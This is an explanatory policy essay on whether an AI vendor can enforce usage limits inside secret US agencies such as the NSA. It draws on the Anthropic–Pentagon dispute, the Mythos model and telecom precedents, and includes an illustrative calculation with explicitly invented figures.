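The government's argument is about who answers for the use of force. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a Secretary, but nobody elected Anthropic's board. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

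This argument is strongest once an operation has begun. Soldiers plan around the tools they have, and a supplier that withdraws one mid-operation may get people killed without knowing what it has interrupted. It would also be strange if the limits of American military power depended on which company had won a contract, or on the opinions of whoever ran that company at the time.

The argument is weaker before anyone has signed a contract. A company that declines to sell a product for a certain purpose isn't commanding the government, which can buy from somebody else. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. His complaint about a "veto" would be stronger if Claude had been the only model available. Claude was hard to replace in February largely because the department had chosen to depend on one model.

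Vendors also know things about their products that customers don't. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the department that he had based his proposed limits on Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing its operations. An aircraft maker can likewise refuse to certify a plane for a certain manoeuvre without taking control of the air force. Hegseth seems to have accepted part of this, since he called the company's concerns "understandable".

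But the comparison applies to only one of Anthropic's two bans. The company argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and tests could show that a later model is. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly about reliability too, but it was also a judgement about what a democracy should do to its own citizens, and a better model would not resolve that objection. Anthropic has no special expertise on that question, but like any supplier, it has the right to refuse work it believes is wrong. The government limits that right only in special cases, such as under the Defense Production Act.

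The phrase "all lawful purposes" doesn't remove the disagreement, because somebody still has to decide what is lawful. Courts and Congress can correct the department's lawyers when the matter is public, but they may never get the chance if the programme is secret. The vendor's refusal can then be one of the few outside checks, provided the vendor finds out about the programme.

A reasonable contract can accommodate both positions. The vendor states its limits and reasons before signing, and the agency accepts the limits or buys elsewhere. Once the agency relies on the model, the vendor gives up any right to stop an operation in progress, but keeps the right to refuse new work and to leave after an agreed period. If the agency wants a use that the contract forbids, it asks for an amendment and accepts the vendor's decision. The department was entitled to reject a contract like this and stop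 using Claude, but it could have done so without declaring the company a danger to national security.

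## Decide whether a vendor's control can work inside a secret agency

A vendor can use its right to refuse work only if it knows what the agency is doing with the model. Intelligence agencies keep such facts from most of their own staff, and the law punishes people who tell outsiders. A contractual limit that works at a health department may therefore be much less effective at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks.

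### What secrecy does to a vendor

A security clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to read a classified file. Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information in the United States, also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". The government therefore decides what a vendor's staff need to know, and it can easily argue that enforcing a company's usage policy is not a governmental function.

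Agencies divide their most sensitive work further into compartments, each with its own list of people who may know about it. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance might help one office use a model to translate intercepted messages without learning that another office uses the same model for something the vendor has forbidden.

The company's directors may also have no right to hear that a customer has broken a usage policy they approved. Anthropic's facility clearance lets the company do classified work, but it doesn't let everyone there see it. The rules for cleared contractors require certain senior people to hold clearances and allow the board to exclude its other members from classified information.

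An employee who tells them anyway risks prison. Section 798 of the federal criminal code sets a maximum of ten years for knowingly disclosing classified information about communications intelligence to an unauthorised person. A prearranged signal, such as a resignation on an agreed day, would probably not avoid the penalty, because it would pass on the same information.

The executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law. But only someone who already has access can tell when officials break this ban, so it doesn't help a vendor that knows nothing about the programme.

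### What an embedded engineer can see and do

Some vendors have staff inside the agencies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA. They guide the agency's use of the Mythos model and customise it for particular applications, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. It is unclear whether they take part in live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

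What such an engineer sees depends on the job. Someone who has to find out why a tool fails will probably see the prompts that failed and some of the data behind them, but may not learn where the data came from, what the office does with the answers or which legal authority it relies on. Without that information, an engineer can mistake a forbidden use for ordinary technical work.

An engineer can decline to build something, such as a connection between the model and a database of Americans' purchases. The office then has to build it without help, which may delay the project but won't necessarily stop it. An engineer who secretly disabled the tool would commit the kind of sabotage that the Department of War said it feared from Anthropic.

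An engineer who suspects wrongdoing can lawfully report it to several people, but most of them work for the government.

| Who hears the report | Whether they may hear classified details | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's manager at the vendor, without access to the programme | No | Withdraw staff without knowing why |
| A vendor's lawyer whom the agency has given access | Yes, within that access | Object to the agency |
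| A supervisor at the agency | Yes, if they have access | Stop the use or pass the report upwards |
| The agency's inspector general | Yes | Investigate and recommend changes |
| The congressional intelligence committees | Yes, by a secure route | Question the agency, publicise what they lawfully can, restrict its funding |

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees of an agency and its contractors bring an "urgent concern" to the inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the committees, so a complaint may take three weeks to reach Congress.

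The act's definition of an urgent concern includes serious violations of law but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If the agency's lawyers have approved a use that only the vendor's policy forbids, the engineer may have nothing to report under the act. A lawful-use clause makes this more likely because the engineer can't cite a breach of contract either.

OpenAI promises to put cleared safety researchers "in the loop" at the Department of War, and says that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. It does not explain what the researchers may report to the company. A vendor's safety lead should settle that before sending anyone. The contract could name two positions at the vendor, perhaps the general counsel and the head of safety, and record that the government has determined both need to know about possible breaches of the usage limits. It would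 also have to give them access to the relevant compartments, which an agency may refuse for its most sensitive work.

### The question about the Maduro raid

The best-documented case of a vendor asking about a secret use followed the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, by US forces. Soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed it with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins, according to Semafor's *Exclusive / Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. The executive got the impression that Anthropic disapproved of its technology being used in the raid. An official told Fox News that the executive was alarmed and informed the Pentagon.

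In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), a senior administration official said that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the Maduro raid, and that the question suggested "they might not approve if it was". Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

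The accounts may differ mainly about what the conversation meant, since it could have seemed routine to one company and alarmed the other. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the government's record whether the Anthropic executive had doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, and he stated publicly on 26 February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

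The raid was world news, so people at Anthropic had reason to wonder about Claude's part in it. They would have no news coverage to prompt questions about a secret programme to search Americans' location data. Anthropic also had to ask through Palantir, an integrator that depended on the Pentagon for business. Palantir told the Pentagon about Anthropic's question, and nothing public suggests that it told Anthropic how the Pentagon had used Claude.

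Under Secretary Emil Michael included this question in his memo as a reason to exclude Anthropic. He later said on a podcast, quoted by Fortune (2026), that he had imagined "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight, and had realised how dependent the department was on one software provider "without another alternative".

Anthropic had leverage at that moment, and officials knew it. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes one as saying that a break would require "an orderly replacement". But the department responded by looking for other suppliers. When a vendor reveals how much a secret customer depends on it, the customer has a reason to end that dependence. Other vendors may also conclude that it is safer not to ask.

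### Mythos at the NSA

In April 2026, while the Department of War was removing Claude, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from two sources that one of the department's own agencies, the NSA, was using a newer Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations because it could attack computer systems, and had named only 12 of them. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using it. Other organisations mostly used it to search their own networks for weaknesses, but the Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using it for offensive operations.

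No public account establishes where the NSA ran Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relays a New York Times report that intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos could run on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term solution for the NSA's classified networks. This suggests that the agency wanted a copy on machines inside those networks.

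In June, however, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The export-control directive of 12 June told Anthropic only to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the company complied by disabling both for everyone, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). If the NSA's offices lost access because of that shutdown, they were using a service that Anthropic could disable. They may instead have had a local copy and stopped using it to obey the order. Arrangements could also have differed across the agency, so an overseer would need to ask about each one.

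GovConWire reported that by late June the government was allowing approved "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 but had not published how it chose them. The episode shows that an off switch can work inside the NSA, but in this case the government ordered its use. Anthropic said at the time that it did not think the security concern justified the order.

The Decoder reports that the contract under negotiation would bar Mythos from processing Americans' data and omit the "any lawful use" clause. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles personally approved the arrangement, and the White House wanted to use it as a template for other companies.

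Anthropic had proposed something similar in February. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, it offered to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States. In return, it wanted a binding promise not to use the models on unclassified commercial data about Americans, such as location records and browsing histories, but the Pentagon refused.

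Anthropic apparently got better terms once the government badly wanted the model. It is debatable how hard Mythos was to replace. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in June that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but they wanted the restrictions lifted and so had a reason to play down Mythos's abilities. Even an equally capable rival might not run on the NSA's older chips. The White House has approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to approval by Congress, and Anthropic would lose this advantage once enough of them arrive.

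A ban on processing Americans' data is also hard to enforce after signing. When the NSA intercepts a foreigner's messages, it also collects the replies of any American who writes back. The contract would have to specify whether those replies count as Americans' data. Anthropic's engineers might recognise a file of US phone numbers if one came up in their work, but they couldn't simply tell their company about it. Anthropic's leverage was probably greatest during negotiations.

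### What telephone and internet companies managed to refuse

Telecommunications companies have faced secret requests from the NSA for much longer, and some of the record is now public.

**Qwest.** In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls since shortly after the attacks of September 2001. Qwest, a phone company based in Denver, had reportedly refused to provide its customers' records. According to a statement from his lawyer, Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive in 2001, asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority and refused the request when he learned that it did not. The details of USA Today's report need some caution, because the paper later said it could not confirm that two other companies it had named, Verizon and BellSouth, had contracts to supply such records.

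Qwest knew about the request because the NSA needed its help to get the records, and it could refuse by not handing them over. The refusal protected its own customers, but the NSA went on collecting records from other companies for years. Nacchio later claimed, while defending himself against insider trading charges, that the agency had punished Qwest by withholding classified contracts. No court has confirmed that claim, and a jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007.

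An AI vendor is in a weaker position than the phone company that the NSA had to ask for records, because an agency with its own copy of a model can start a new task without asking anyone.

The Protect America Act of 2007 let the government order communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo refused and challenged the orders it received before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally sits in secret. In April 2008 the court ordered Yahoo to comply.

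The government asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day if Yahoo refused to comply. According to Yahoo's lawyer Marc Zwillinger, it also wanted the fines to double every week. At that rate, the first four weeks would have cost about $26 million and the first twelve about $7.2 billion, roughly Yahoo's entire revenue for 2008. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August. The appeal court published a redacted opinion in 2009 that left out Yahoo's name, and the government released the main documents only in 2014.

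Yahoo knew what the government wanted and could have withheld it, but had no legal right to do so after the court's order. It also fought without public support, because its customers couldn't know it was resisting. Anthropic argued with the Department of War in public, which brought it allies as well as a blacklisting. A vendor fighting over a classified order might have neither publicity nor allies.

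By 2008, customers had filed about 40 lawsuits over the phone companies' reported help with warrantless surveillance. That July, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss such cases if the Attorney General certified certain facts. It was enough, for example, that the company had acted on a written request stating that the president had authorised the programme and that somebody had determined it to be lawful. This protection covered help given between September 2001 and January 2007. A federal judge dismissed the main group of lawsuits in 2009, and an appeal court upheld the immunity provisions in 2011.

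The immunity weakened a reason for companies to refuse future requests, though it didn't force any company to cooperate with past ones. A company's lawyers can tell an agency that the company's customers might sue, but that warning is less persuasive if Congress has already given immunity to companies that took the risk. Whether this law would protect an AI vendor that assists an intelligence agency is untested.

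### Four conditions for a working control

These cases suggest four conditions that a vendor has to meet to stop a forbidden use inside a secret agency.

1. **The vendor learns of the use.** Qwest and Yahoo learned because the government needed their help. Microsoft learned about Unit 8200's phone recordings from a newspaper. The information also has to reach somebody at the vendor who can make a decision, because an engineer who knows but can't tell that person doesn't satisfy this condition.

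2. **It can act.** The vendor must control an access key, a server or something else the model needs. Alternatively, it must be able to make a cloud operator or integrator act on its behalf.

3. **It may lawfully act.** The contract has to allow a refusal, and no court or government order may forbid it. A vendor that has only a classified report as evidence may also be unable to defend its decision in court.

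4. **The agency cannot replace the model in time.** If it has a tested substitute, the forbidden work continues after a short interruption.

State secrecy can also prevent a court from resolving a contract dispute. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two companies building a stealth aircraft argued that the Navy had withheld secret information they needed to finish the job. The Supreme Court held that it could not decide this defence without exposing state secrets, and left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. If a dispute over a classified AI contract ended the same way, an agency with a running copy of the model could keep using it, and a vendor that had shut down a hosted service might not have to restore it.

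### An illustration with invented numbers

A rough calculation shows how quickly these conditions reduce a vendor's control. Suppose an agency starts using a model in a way that the contract forbids. The example uses invented figures and assumes, for simplicity, that the vendor is willing and legally allowed to stop the model.

| Arrangement | Chance of learning | Chance of being able to stop it | Chance that there is no timely substitute | All three |
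|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted service | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | About 0.24 |
| Government cloud | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| Air-gapped network | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The vendor would stop about one in four forbidden uses on its own service, and one in 29 in a government cloud. On the air-gapped network, it might occasionally learn of a forbidden use through a leak, but it could do nothing about the copy of the model already there.

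Each later factor applies only to the cases that remain. In the government cloud, for instance, 0.7 is the chance that the vendor, once it has learned of the use, can get the cloud operator to stop the model.

The legal condition would reduce the results further. If the vendor had an even chance of being allowed to act, the figure for the hosted service would fall from 0.24 to 0.12. A law that protected vendors from punishment for a good-faith refusal would help raise that chance and make them more willing to act.

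### What each reform would change

The next table changes one or two of the invented numbers at a time. A "cleared reviewer" is a person both sides accept who has access to the relevant compartments and is allowed to tell the vendor's named officials about a breach.

| Reform | What it raises | Arrangement | Change | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewer | Learning | Government cloud | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.14 |
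| Operator must act on the vendor's request | Ability to stop | Government cloud | 0.7 to 0.95 | About 0.05 |
| Timed licence | Ability to stop | Air-gapped network | 0 to 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Cleared reviewer and timed licence | Both | Air-gapped network | 0.02 to 0.4, and 0 to 0.6 | 0.12 |
| The same limit for every vendor | Lack of a substitute | Vendor-hosted service | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.38 |

In the government cloud, adding a reviewer improves the result much more than a better arrangement with the operator does, because the vendor rarely learns of the use. On an air-gapped network, a reviewer alone changes nothing in this calculation and a timed licence alone changes very little, so a vendor that negotiates for either should try to get both.

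The last reform is hard for companies to arrange themselves. Competitors who agree to refuse the same customer may break antitrust law, and a single company outside the agreement could supply a substitute. Congress could instead set a common limit by statute, which would bind the agency directly and give the government its own duty to enforce it.

Agencies are currently moving toward having substitute models ready. If a second model cuts the chance that an agency has no substitute from 0.5 to 0.05, the hosted vendor's result drops from 0.24 to about 0.02. A standby model is good preparation for a legitimate cut-off, so an overseer can't sensibly ask the agency to give it up. The overseer should instead check that every standby model comes with the same restrictions and the same reviewer.

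### Where the numbers mislead

The calculation treats an agency's choice of arrangement as unrelated to what the agency plans to do. But an office that expects an objection can move the work to a closed network, limit who knows about it and prepare a substitute before it starts. The forbidden uses would then be concentrated where the vendor has least control, so an average over all of the agency's work would overstate how well the control works.

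If an agency ran 20 separate forbidden programmes in the government cloud, each with a 0.035 chance of being stopped, the vendor would have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.965²⁰) of stopping at least one. That combined figure can look more reassuring than it should, because on average more than 19 of the 20 would continue. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the prospect of even one exposure would deter an agency that feared a scandal.

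The zero for the air-gapped network refers only to the vendor's power to stop the copy it has delivered. A vendor that learns of a forbidden use can still withhold its next model, and an inspector general who receives a report can press the agency to stop.

The calculation also counts every stop as a success, even though a vendor that knows only some of the facts may halt lawful work, perhaps during an operation. The Maduro episode shows how easily two companies can misread each other even in an ordinary conversation. A reviewer with access to the whole programme could check the facts before the vendor acts, which would also benefit the agency.
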